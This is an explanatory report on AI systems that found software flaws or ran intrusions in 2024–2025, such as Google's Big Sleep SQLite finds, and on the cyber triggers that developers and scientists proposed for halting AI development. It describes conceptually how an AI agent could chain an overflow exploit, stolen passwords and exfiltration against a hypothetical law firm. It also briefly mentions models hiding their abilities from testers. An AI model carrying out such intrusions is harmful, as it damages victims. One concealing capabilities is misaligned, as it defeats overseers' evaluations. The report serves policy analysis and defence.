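# AI-found software flaws and AI-run intrusions of 2024–2025, measured against proposed triggers for halting AI development

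## Software flaws, intrusions and halt triggers: what the terms mean

Large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write code. With the right tools, they can also search code for security flaws and break into computers. In 2024 and 2025 this work moved from practice exercises to real software and victims. An AI system from Google found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and another, from the company XBOW, took first place in a ranking of hackers who report flaws for rewards. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign largely through Anthropic's model.

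Scientists, companies and policy writers have published conditions under which AI development should stop or face restrictions. Each condition, called a trigger, pairs something an AI system can do, or has done, with a prescribed response. The most drastic response is a halt, which stops the training or development of models rather than limiting who may use them. No episode of 2024 or 2025 led to a halt, but in August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on an unreleased model because of a cyber threshold in its own safety policy.

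### From a coding mistake to stolen data

Suppose a small company sells a program called Courier that law firms use to receive large files from clients over the web. When a file arrives, Courier copies its name into a block of memory that holds 256 characters, but the programmer forgot to check the name's length. If someone uploads a file with a 300-character name, the last 44 characters spill into the neighbouring memory, where Courier keeps the address of the instruction it should run next.

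That mistake is a vulnerability. The US standards agency NIST lists more than a dozen official definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, some broad enough to cover careless office procedures. The one that fits Courier is narrower and defines a vulnerability as a mistake in software that causes or permits behaviour its makers did not intend.

Courier may run for years before anyone notices its flaw. The finder could be a tester at the company, an outside researcher or a criminal. A common method is fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. As long as the makers do not know about the vulnerability, no fix exists and it is a zero-day. After it becomes public it is an n-day, as TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* explains. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) count only vulnerabilities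 that attackers used before a patch was public, and they found 90 in 2025. A flaw that a researcher discovers and quietly reports is not counted, though it is a zero-day in the ordinary sense. Headlines about AI and zero-days usually use the ordinary sense.

A 300-character name by itself only makes Courier crash. To do more, an attacker has to choose characters that make the overwritten address point to instructions the attacker wants to run, and has to get past the protections in modern operating systems. An exploit is working code or a procedure that does this. Developing one may take far longer than finding the flaw, and for some flaws nobody ever manages to develop one.

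Once the makers learn of the problem, they add the missing length check and release a new version, called the patch. The patch protects only the firms that install it. Attackers can also use it to find where the flaw was. Charrier and colleagues report that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its widespread use by several groups is shrinking.

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system together with what the intruder does there afterwards. NIST's *intrusion* entry also covers attempts to get in, but a failed attempt is better kept separate when the question is what an attacker achieved. Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin divided intrusions into seven stages in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), and an attack through Courier would pass through all of them:

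1. Reconnaissance: the intruder looks for law firms whose websites run Courier.
2. Weaponization: the intruder joins the exploit to a small program for remote control.
3. Delivery: the intruder uploads the file with the doctored name.
4. Exploitation: the name overflows its space in memory and the intruder's code runs.
5. Installation: that code installs the remote-control program, so that access survives a restart.
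6. Command and control: the program contacts a server the intruder controls and waits for orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder goes after what the attack was for.

The last stage is often the longest. The machine that runs Courier holds little of value, but an administrator once logged in to it and left a password behind. The intruder uses that password to enter the firm's document archive, a step known as lateral movement, then gathers the case files and sends them out, which is called exfiltration. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a more detailed catalogue with 14 categories, has separate columns for credential theft, lateral movement, collection and exfiltration.

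Hutchins and colleagues concluded from the sequence that defenders can stop an attack by blocking any one stage, because the intruder has to succeed at all of them. For the same reason, a new exploit gains an intruder little if the rest of the attack reuses tools that the defenders already recognise. They also point out that the exploitation stage can target people instead of software, as when an employee opens a malicious attachment, so an intrusion doesn't require a zero-day. Finding flaws and carrying out intrusions are therefore different skills, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other.

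A hardened target is a system that its owners patch, monitor and protect according to good practice. A hardened law firm would keep Courier on a separate part of its network, stop it from contacting unknown servers, leave no passwords where an intruder could easily find them and have someone read the logs. These measures don't remove the zero-day, but an intruder who uses it could still fail at several later steps. Hardening is a matter of degree. Hutchins and colleagues wrote their paper because well-resourced groups kept getting into organisations that had patched diligently.

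### How an AI agent does such work

A language model alone only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that search code or run commands. When the model writes a command, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model then writes another command. This loop can run for hundreds of steps without a new human prompt, unless the operators build in an approval gate, where a person must agree before the agent continues.

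Google Project Zero's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) reproduces parts of such a run, the one that found the SQLite flaw. Project Zero is Google's team that looks for zero-days, and Big Sleep is the agent it built with Google DeepMind. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones, and asked the agent to look for related problems that might still be unfixed. They chose this task because a known change gives the model a concrete starting point, unlike an open-ended search.

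In the successful run, Gemini 1.5 Pro summarised one change and proposed that SQLite might mishandle certain conditions in a database query. It read the relevant functions with a code browser, then ran a test in a debugger, a tool for observing a program as it runs. The test failed because it needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked. The model identified the cause from the error message, searched the code for a built-in feature to replace the extension, and wrote a new query using that feature. That query eventually crashed the program.

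The crash came from a slightly different bug than the one the model had been looking for. SQLite uses the column number −1 to mark a row's identifier, and one function treated −1 as an ordinary column number. The model had described the problem vaguely before the crash, but after seeing the crash output it wrote an accurate explanation and a report that the researchers judged almost ready to send.

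Much of the agent's usefulness here comes from checking its guesses. A wrong guess wastes only one run, and a crash confirms a right one without anyone's judgment. Parts of an intrusion give equally clear feedback, since a stolen password either opens the archive or does not. With a network scanner and a password-testing tool in place of the debugger, the agent can use the same loop of guessing and checking to attack a law firm, though it has no such test for deciding which of the firm's files are worth stealing.

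### If a model can do X, then Y must follow

Most of the companies' triggers take the form of if-then commitments, an idea that Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, once a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if necessary to get them ready. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire.

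In the primer's worked example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. Karnofsky suggests reading "substantial" as more than 10 percent. If a model has this ability, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably keep such advice from determined users, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer who can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

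The usual response to a tripwire is to add protections, with a halt as the fallback if they are not ready. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before a model has the full capability. The tests that developers run are mostly easier than the real task, so a failure is reassuring, but a pass is only weak evidence that the model can do the task. A commitment can allow for this by taking effect when results suggest that the model is near the tripwire.

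Conditional commitments are appealing partly for political reasons. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year can sign the same commitment as people who never expect them, because signers have to do little until the condition is met. The commitments also have clear weaknesses, many of which Karnofsky lists. Voluntary promises are unlikely to hold against large commercial opportunities, and a developer may write in an escape clause in case a less careful rival is about to pull ahead. Nobody can fully rule out that a model has a given capability. Commitments made in advance may also be a poor fit for risks that build up through many smaller incidents, such as those from cybercrime, and society may do better to notice these risks and react to them.

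*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares company policies, lists conditions for halting deployment separately from conditions for halting development. The two are different because a company can withhold a model from customers and still continue training it.

### Red lines, capability thresholds and predictions

A red line is a trigger in the form of a prohibition. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, separates prohibited uses, which bind people, from prohibited behaviours, which developers must make their systems incapable of. The essay also calls for definitions precise enough to test. That standard is demanding for lines such as the one on cyberattacks in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024),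 which refers to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" without giving a sum. IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together Chinese and Western scientists. Its statement asks governments to act but does not bind them.

A capability threshold is a level of capability that a developer defines in its own safety policy and tests its models against. An early example was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The 2025 version has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it goes to customers, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Critical level led to the August 2026 pause. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra, and was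 pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Red lines and thresholds can overlap. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement by the end of 2026, cites OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level as a red line already in operation. The campaign does not endorse any specific red line itself.

Predictions differ from triggers because they don't require anyone to act. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, December 2025) reports that OpenAI expected its models' hacking ability to keep rising. Their score on a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in breaking into practice systems, had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. OpenAI added that it was preparing as though each new model could reach High. Only the High threshold, not the predicted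 rise, obliges the company to act. IDAIS, which drew its red line on cyberattacks in 2024, has also made predictions. In London in April 2026, it warned that attackers with limited skills could gain some state-level cyber capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's account of the meeting (2026). If that happens, it will not by itself meet a trigger.

### Which triggers existed when

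All the triggers except the Global Call were public before the 2025 episodes, so ignorance of them does not explain the lack of a halt. The Global Call's launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), appeared about a week after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign but before it made the campaign public. The Global Call's website now gives a detailed example of a cyber red line, but the surrounding text mentions events of 2026, so the example may have been written after every episode in the table. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed two cyber tripwires two months after the SQLite discovery.

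| Date | Trigger published | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (general threshold for catastrophic misuse) | |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, first *Preparedness Framework* | |
| 11 March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing red lines | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | |
| Early October 2024 | | Big Sleep's SQLite flaw reported to the developers and fixed |
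| 10 December 2024 | Karnofsky, candidate tripwires | |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, revised *Preparedness Framework* | |
| June 2025 | | XBOW announces first place in the US ranking of the bug-bounty platform HackerOne |
| July 2025 | | Google announces that Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965 |
| August 2025 | | Anthropic reports a data-extortion campaign run with its coding agent |
| Mid-September 2025 | | Anthropic detects the espionage campaign, which it discloses in November |
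| 22 September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | |

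## What the proposed cyber triggers required

The triggers in the table above share a subject and not much else. Some concern what an AI system can do by itself, others what a person can do with its help, and only a few mention damage. Breaking each one into the same six elements makes them easier to compare:

- Novelty: must the AI find a flaw or devise a method that nobody knew before?
- Working exploit: is finding a flaw enough, or must the AI also turn it into an attack?
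- Target: what kind of system must the attack work on, and how well protected?
- Autonomy: how much may a human do along the way?
- Scale: how many flaws or victims must there be, or how much faster or cheaper must attacks become?
- Harm: how much damage must follow, or become likely?

### The red lines of IDAIS and the Global Call

The shortest trigger dates from March 2024, when IDAIS declared that no AI system should have the ability to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm." This requires only autonomy and serious harm, so an agent that emptied a company's accounts by itself would cross the line even if it used a ten-year-old exploit. Finding a hundred zero-days would not be enough if the agent handed them to a person who carried out the attacks.

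Such an ability is awkward to test for because nobody loses money when an agent completes an attack alone on a practice network. The tester has to estimate what the same attack would cost a real victim. IDAIS left this problem to later work, but asked for workable tests before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing its red lines. It put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross them. A model could also pass a cyber test by hiding what it can do, and another red line addresses this by forbidding systems that consistently mislead designers or regulators about their ability to cross the rest.

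The IDAIS statement proposed a system of regulation, with no instruction to stop a particular training run. Governments would register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and countries would get access to global markets only if their rules passed an international audit. IDAIS expected this system to prevent both the development and deployment of systems that breach its red lines, but it would restrict development only after governments passed the necessary laws. According to Tsinghua University, the group was still asking states two years later, in London, to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks as a common threat.

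The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives a longer example on its website. It would ban "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", and says the ban should cover at least three things: mass deception that novices can carry out with AI to steal passwords, autonomous attacks that complete every stage of an intrusion into hardened critical infrastructure, and finding and exploiting zero-days systematically faster than defenders can patch. This list may have been written after the 2025 episodes, so an episode that fits it would not show that anyone ignored a warning.

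The example also covers only release, so a company that trained such an agent but did not release it would comply. The campaign's example for AI systems that copy themselves without permission bans development too.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's December 2023 draft had four levels of cyber risk. At Low, a model helps attackers only with work such as translation or sorting stolen documents. At Medium, it makes skilled operators more productive at key tasks, for example by saving them more than half their time. OpenAI left finding vulnerabilities out of the lowest levels because it judged that harm at that stage comes more from building an exploit and using it against someone than from identifying individual flaws.

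In the draft, a model would reach High if it could develop proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets with no human help, or if it could carry out a whole operation after a person gave it a detailed strategy. OpenAI's example of a high-value exploit is one that takes over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything. Critical made both conditions stricter. The first required functional zero-day exploits of every severity, "across all software projects", and the second required the model to devise a novel strategy itself, given only a goal.

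OpenAI planned to test each model with and without its safeguards, and the draft allowed further development only if the model scored High or lower with them. A model that scored Critical without safeguards could therefore stay in training if they lowered its score to High.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the draft but thought its Critical thresholds were too high, because a mistake at that level could be irreversible. His objection is persuasive for the cyber threshold, because nobody could test a model on all software projects, so it was nearly impossible to show that a model had reached Critical by the first route.

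The April 2025 version removed that problem. OpenAI now places a model at Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools and without human intervention, the model can develop working zero-day exploits of all severities in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second, whose wording is almost unchanged, is that the model can devise a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

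The High threshold changed more. A model now reaches it by removing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. It no longer has to produce exploits like those used against iPhones. OpenAI also dropped the Medium level, which contained the only number in its cyber thresholds.

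Neither level requires that any harm has occurred. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it uses this definition to choose which capabilities to track. A tracked capability must offer a plausible route to such harm, and the outcome must be "net new", meaning out of reach with the tools that existed in about 2021. Whether a model reaches a level then depends only on what it can do. An intrusion that costs its victims a few million dollars can be evidence of the model's ability, but the size of the loss doesn't determine the level.

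Besides safeguards before release, High requires security controls during development. To use the model widely inside the company, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model acting against its instructions. At Critical, the level that OpenAI could not rule out for Astra in August 2026, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Read literally, this lets development resume once the standards are written, but the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while development continues, so written standards alone would not be enough. A group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

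### Thresholds at other companies

Most of the other company thresholds followed the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where leading developers pledged to set out the point at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Each developer could decide where that point lay. Karnofsky counted sixteen companies that planned to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France.

Not all AI companies had published cyber triggers. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, an analysis from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) counted six firms that had promised a framework but not published one, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published nor promised one. Nvidia and Cohere acknowledged cyber risk without stating their thresholds. Even perfectly worded company triggers would therefore have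 covered only part of the industry.

Meta starts from outcomes rather than abilities. Cyber 1 is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected by best practices such as full patching and multi-factor login. The AI must achieve a goal like ransoming the company or stealing its most important intellectual property, and do it quickly or for much less than criminals charge for it. Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-protected software before defenders can find and patch them. Meta specifies flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. Cyber 3 concerns large-scale fraud.

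Meta also lists the abilities that would make each outcome possible, which are easier to test than the outcomes themselves. For Cyber 1, the ability is reliably solving complex capture-the-flag exercises at a professional level. A model could do this and still fail in a real company's network, where nobody has planted a solution.

The threshold set by Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, applies if a model cuts a malicious expert's cost of discovering new zero-days, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold. For example, if finding a zero-day in some product now costs such an expert $200,000, the model would have to cut that to $20,000 or less. The zero-day condition does not require a working exploit. The threshold also covers access to a major government's classified information, and cases where a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and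 $1 million of computing power has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

The remaining companies mostly describe uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using the model. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. Compared with other publicly available research and tools, the model must give this person "material uplift" in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities, and must automate the development and use of exploits for them.

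Microsoft rates a model High if it meaningfully helps attackers of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks. A model is Critical if it helps a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enables well-funded experts to develop and execute novel strategies against hardened targets.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind are less specific. Anthropic's 2025 policy refers to the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" and gives zero-day discovery, complex malware and hard-to-detect intrusions as examples. Jackson and colleagues list no risk level for this ability. Google DeepMind's threshold is "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". It doesn't specify the attacker's skill or resources.

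Despite these differences, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, sees two recurring conditions in its members' policies. One is that a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is that it carries out entire attacks without human intervention. The Forum also notes that the policies generally include little about what skilled, well-funded groups could do with a model, though such groups may be able to cause the greatest harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. This gap matters for a campaign by a state-sponsored group, whose operators may already know how to hack but could gain a great deal from having a model do the work.

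### Karnofsky's tripwires and the price of a catastrophe

The company policies gave little explanation of why their thresholds were set where they were, and Karnofsky wrote the December 2024 tripwires partly to explain the reasoning behind such thresholds. He wanted each tripwire to correspond to a plausible way society could be harmed, to call for safeguards that take a long time to prepare, to guide the design of a demanding test, and to describe an ability that AI might gain fairly soon. He also required that the ability, without safeguards, create a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

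The figures are high because safeguards are expensive, especially if they delay useful applications. Karnofsky also counted only the damage that would remain after society reacted. If AI made fraud easier, for example, early cases might lead banks to improve detection before losses grew very large.

One of his cyber tripwires is an AI that would make a moderately resourced state programme as technically capable at hacking as the top intelligence services, especially at stealing AI models and disabling critical infrastructure at scale. To test for this, hackers of the kind these programmes employ would use the model to attempt attacks on consenting partners that are as difficult as the best historical ones.

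The other, narrower tripwire is an AI that dramatically accelerates the discovery of novel, high-value vulnerabilities or exploits. Because it concerns the rate of discovery, no single discovery can meet it. Developers could test for it by giving experienced vulnerability researchers early access to a model and measuring how much more they find. Where a tripwire requires a numerical threshold, Karnofsky generally offers an illustrative one in a footnote, which anyone who adopts the tripwire may adjust to their own tolerance for risk.

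He acknowledged that his evidence on damage was thinner for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. The main precedent is NotPetya, malware that spread in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. He thought damage could plausibly reach tens of billions of dollars a year if AI made the exploits behind such attacks far more common and defenders could not keep up. But many years pass without such an attack, and damage appeared to be trending downward. He also thought software developers might make the most use of the narrower ability, by finding and fixing their own flaws first.

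NotPetya's damage only just reaches Karnofsky's lower limit, and OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" is at least twenty times as much. xAI, which had a refusal policy for cyber misuse but no cyber threshold, defined a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a tenth of the damage from NotPetya. Companies may therefore disagree a great deal about what counts as a cyber catastrophe, even if they agree that AI must not cause one. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which tries to turn test results into estimates of risk, describes its figures as highly uncertain because they rest on a small sample and fragmentary evidence.

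Karnofsky suggested that if a model crossed a cyber tripwire, its value for attack and defence should be assessed intensively before it was deployed widely or more powerful versions were developed. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His scheme lets development continue by default, so these ties are a reason to examine it closely, though the criteria are public and anyone can apply stricter thresholds.

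### The triggers side by side

In the table, a dash means that the wording leaves an element open. "Or" separates alternative ways of meeting the same trigger.

| Trigger | Novelty | Working exploit | Target | Autonomy | Scale | Harm | Prescribed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, 2024 | – | – | – | AI acts autonomously | – | Serious financial losses or equivalent | Regulation to prevent development and deployment |
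| OpenAI High, 2023 | Optional | Proof of concept, or – | Hardened | No human intervention, or detailed strategy supplied | High-value exploits, or – | – | No deployment |
| OpenAI Critical, 2023 | Zero-days, or novel strategy | Functional, or – | All software projects, or hardened targets | No human intervention, or only a goal supplied | Exploits of all severities, or – | – | Halt to development, unless safeguards lower the score |
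| OpenAI High, 2025 | – | –, or yes | Reasonably hardened, or – | Automated | Removes bottlenecks to growth | – | Safeguards |
| OpenAI Critical, 2025 | Zero-days, or novel strategy | Functional, or – | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | No human intervention, or only a goal supplied | Exploits of all severities, or – | – | Halt to development until standards exist |
| Meta Cyber 1 | – | – | Corporate network with best-practice protection | Automated from end to end | Fast, or far below criminal prices | Goal such as ransom or major theft | None in the threshold itself |
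| Meta Cyber 2 | Zero-days | Reliable | Popular, well-protected software | Automated | Before defenders can patch | – | None in the threshold itself |
| Magic | New zero-days, or – | – | –, or critical infrastructure, or government secrets | Human attacker with AI help | Tenfold cost cut, or – | – | None in the threshold itself |
| Amazon | New vulnerabilities | Yes | – | Human attacker, automated exploits | – | – | None in the threshold itself |
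| Microsoft High | Example only | Example only | Includes critical infrastructure | Human attacker with AI help | – | Highly disruptive or destructive | None in the threshold itself |
| Microsoft Critical | –, or novel strategy | Yes, or – | –, or hardened | Human attacker with AI help | – | – | None in the threshold itself |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Example only | Example only | – | AI enhances or automates | – | Destructive attacks | None in the threshold itself |
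| Google DeepMind, 2025 | – | – | – | AI gives uplift | – | Added expected harm at severe scale | None in the threshold itself |
| Karnofsky, state programme | – | – | Especially AI models and infrastructure | Human attackers with AI help | Level of top intelligence services | Over $10 billion plausible | Safeguards, with delay if needed |
| Karnofsky, vulnerabilities | Novel | Either flaw or exploit | – | – | Dramatically faster discovery | Over $10 billion plausible | Safeguards, with delay if needed |
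| Global Call, current example | –, or zero-days | –, or yes | Critical infrastructure, or – | –, or fully autonomous | –, or faster than patching | Capable of disruption | No uncontrolled release |

OpenAI ties its Critical level to a stop in both versions. For the six entries from Meta, Magic, Amazon and Microsoft, and for those from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies state the response elsewhere in their policies, so the threshold's wording alone doesn't settle whether training would stop. Jackson and colleagues found that company responses vary widely and include protecting the model against theft, limiting who may use it, monitoring users and training the model to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum says thresholds also help companies decide when to restrict development.

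Small differences in wording can decide whether an attack meets a trigger. Suppose that an agent, told only to steal a law firm's case files, finds the missing length check in Courier, the file-transfer program described earlier. It writes an exploit, gets through the firm's hardened defences and takes the files, costing the firm $2 million. The attack crosses IDAIS's line if $2 million counts as a serious loss. It doesn't meet Karnofsky's narrower tripwire, which depends on a rate, which can't be established from one flaw. Whether it meets Meta's Cyber 2 depends on how well hidden the flaw was, and a flaw that ordinary fuzzing would have found in an afternoon doesn't qualify.

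OpenAI's Critical level is the hardest to judge. The attack does not meet the first criterion, because one file-transfer program is not "many" critical systems. The second criterion requires a novel strategy, and apart from the zero-day, the agent did what intruders have done for decades. But when OpenAI explains why novel operations are dangerous, it gives the use of novel zero-days as an example. The attack would not count on a strict reading of "novel", but it might on a reading based on that example, and OpenAI would then have to halt development.

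If a person had stepped in halfway to choose which files to steal, the attack would no longer be fully autonomous, and it would be doubtful whether it met IDAIS's line or OpenAI's second route. The person's involvement would make no difference under Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds, which already include a human attacker.

### Vague words and the case for early thresholds

Jackson and colleagues think that wording of this kind is too weak to support decisions about development and deployment. They object first to qualifiers such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", which the policies leave undefined. A company can interpret them more strictly or more loosely as its models improve, without changing the text. The Frontier Model Forum concedes much of this, saying that developers must use their own judgment about how much uplift is significant and that there is little agreement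 on best practice in security.

Many policies also lack a fixed baseline. They measure how much a new model adds to what existing AI already offers, rather than to what people could do without AI. Amazon, for example, compares its models with public tools. Each time someone releases a stronger public model, the next one has to be more dangerous to provide the same uplift, so Amazon's threshold rises without anyone deciding to raise it. OpenAI's reference to the tools of 2021 avoids this problem, but it governs which capabilities the company tracks and is not in the wording of the cyber thresholds.

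The Berkeley group also objects that the thresholds are yes/no cut-offs, where risk managers in other fields would use probabilities. It proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams that use probabilities to link variables such as a model's abilities and an attacker's behaviour, so that analysts can update the estimated risk as evidence arrives. This would make the reasoning behind a decision easier to inspect, but someone would still have to decide what probability is high enough to stop a training run. Jackson and colleagues accept that thresholds need such decision points, including points for halting development. Their worked example is phishing, so they offer no replacement for the triggers on zero-days or autonomous intrusions.

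A further criticism is that many thresholds don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model, so a company might test with novices and underestimate what an expert could do. Another is that the focus on novel, spectacular attacks may draw attention away from ordinary methods that AI makes cheaper. The group gives Meta's Cyber 1 as an example of an event that is still improbable. This second criticism applies better to a company's whole risk policy than to a trigger for halting development, which should be reserved for something exceptional. Still, a great deal of damage could build up through familiar attacks without setting off any of the stricter triggers.

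Few of the thresholds include numbers that would resolve these complaints. Magic uses the tenfold cut, and Meta uses the month of expert work. OpenAI used the doubling of productivity but dropped it in 2025, for reasons that Jackson and colleagues could not establish. Numerical thresholds also need a baseline, because the cost of finding a zero-day varies enormously from one product to another.

Karnofsky knew that the early tripwires were rough but argued for setting them anyway. Thorough research on every threshold, test and safeguard could take years, and AI companies were not pausing their work to wait for it. He reasoned that if companies could build stronger models without a settled analysis of the risks, they could also commit to safeguards without one and improve the details as they learned.

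He also explained that vague wording had done little harm while models still failed the easy tests, because they fell short of the threshold on almost any reading. Once models start to pass those tests, whether they meet the threshold can depend on how the wording is read. He proposed preparing in advance the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. A model that did well on them might still lack the dangerous ability, but nobody would have a better way to find out. He thought the developer of such a model should assume a strong possibility that it had the ability and act accordingly, even if that required considerable sacrifice.

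## Finding unknown flaws in widely used software

An AI system that finds a zero-day may be the first to notice the flaw, or it may be rediscovering one that attackers have kept secret. Either case would meet a trigger that requires a zero-day, since the flaw only has to be unknown to the software's makers. The two cases differ as evidence of ability, because finding a flaw is much easier for a searcher who already knows that it exists and roughly where it is.

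### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw of 2024

Google's researchers chose SQLite as Big Sleep's target partly because another AI system had just found a bug in it during the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. At the semifinal in August 2024, the competitors' systems found 22 flaws that the organisers had planted and one real flaw, which was in SQLite (DARPA, 2024). It was a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use a memory address that points nowhere and usually crashes. Google Project Zero wanted to see whether Big Sleep could find something more serious.

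The agent was doing variant analysis, which means looking for problems related to a recent code change. When developers fix a mistake, a similar one often survives elsewhere in the code. Attackers keep finding and exploiting these remaining mistakes, which suggests that fuzzing misses them. In the successful run, the flaw was only loosely related to the code change the agent started from. The team says this is also common when humans do variant analysis, since understanding one bug often leads a researcher to other problems.

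The flaw was in the code behind generate_series, a feature that produces a list of numbers as though they were rows in a table. When a query sets a condition on one of the columns, a function records the condition in a small array. It works out the position by subtracting 1 from the column number. The row identifier has the column number −1, so its position comes out as −2, and the function writes to memory two places before the array begins. This is a stack buffer underflow: the stack is the memory where a running function keeps its working data, and the write lands below the buffer instead of inside it. (Courier's flaw, in the earlier example, runs off the other end.)

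Big Sleep confirmed the flaw with one short query that asked generate_series for the row with identifier 1. The copy of SQLite it was testing had debug assertions switched on, which are checks that stop a program when something that should always be true is false. One of them required the position to be 0, 1 or 2. The query failed that check, and the program stopped.

Release versions of SQLite leave out such checks, so the bad write goes ahead. In Google's tests, it overwrote half of a stored memory address that the function used again moments later. The team judged that an attacker could probably exploit this, which is a well-founded opinion but weaker evidence than a working attack.

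Years of automated testing had missed the flaw even though the query that triggered it was short, partly through bad luck in how people had set up the tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which continually fuzzes open-source projects, used a build of SQLite without generate_series. A second setup had an older version of the function that did not contain the mistake. A third covered the right program, but few people seem to have used it.

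The researchers then tried to find the flaw by fuzzing the right program themselves. They made sure the sample inputs included the necessary keywords and ran AFL, a standard fuzzer, for 150 CPU-hours without finding it. Fuzzers usually keep the inputs that reach new parts of a program and build on those, but that helped little here. AFL seemed able to find the flaw quickly only if one of its samples was already very close to the crashing query.

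This comparison is somewhat biased in the agent's favor, because AFL changes its inputs at random and most random changes to a database query produce invalid queries that SQLite rejects immediately. The team acknowledged this in 2024, saying that a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities.

SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release, so it never reached ordinary users. Google called the find the first public example of an AI agent discovering an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The claim depends on the word "exploitable", given the bug from DARPA's semifinal two months earlier.

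### CVE-2025-6965, which attackers already knew

In July 2025 Google announced a second SQLite find. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had discovered a critical flaw "based on intel" from the company's threat analysts (Walker, 2025). He said the flaw was "known only to threat actors" and was about to be used. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

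Google told The Hacker News (2025) that its analysts had seen traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not immediately tell what the flaw was. They passed their limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, added in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news* (2025) that a person doing the agent's job would have had to pore over two versions of the source code and spot the flaw by eye. Neither Joyce nor Walker describes the clues, but if the clues pointed to SQLite and a particular pair of versions, they had already eliminated most of the search.

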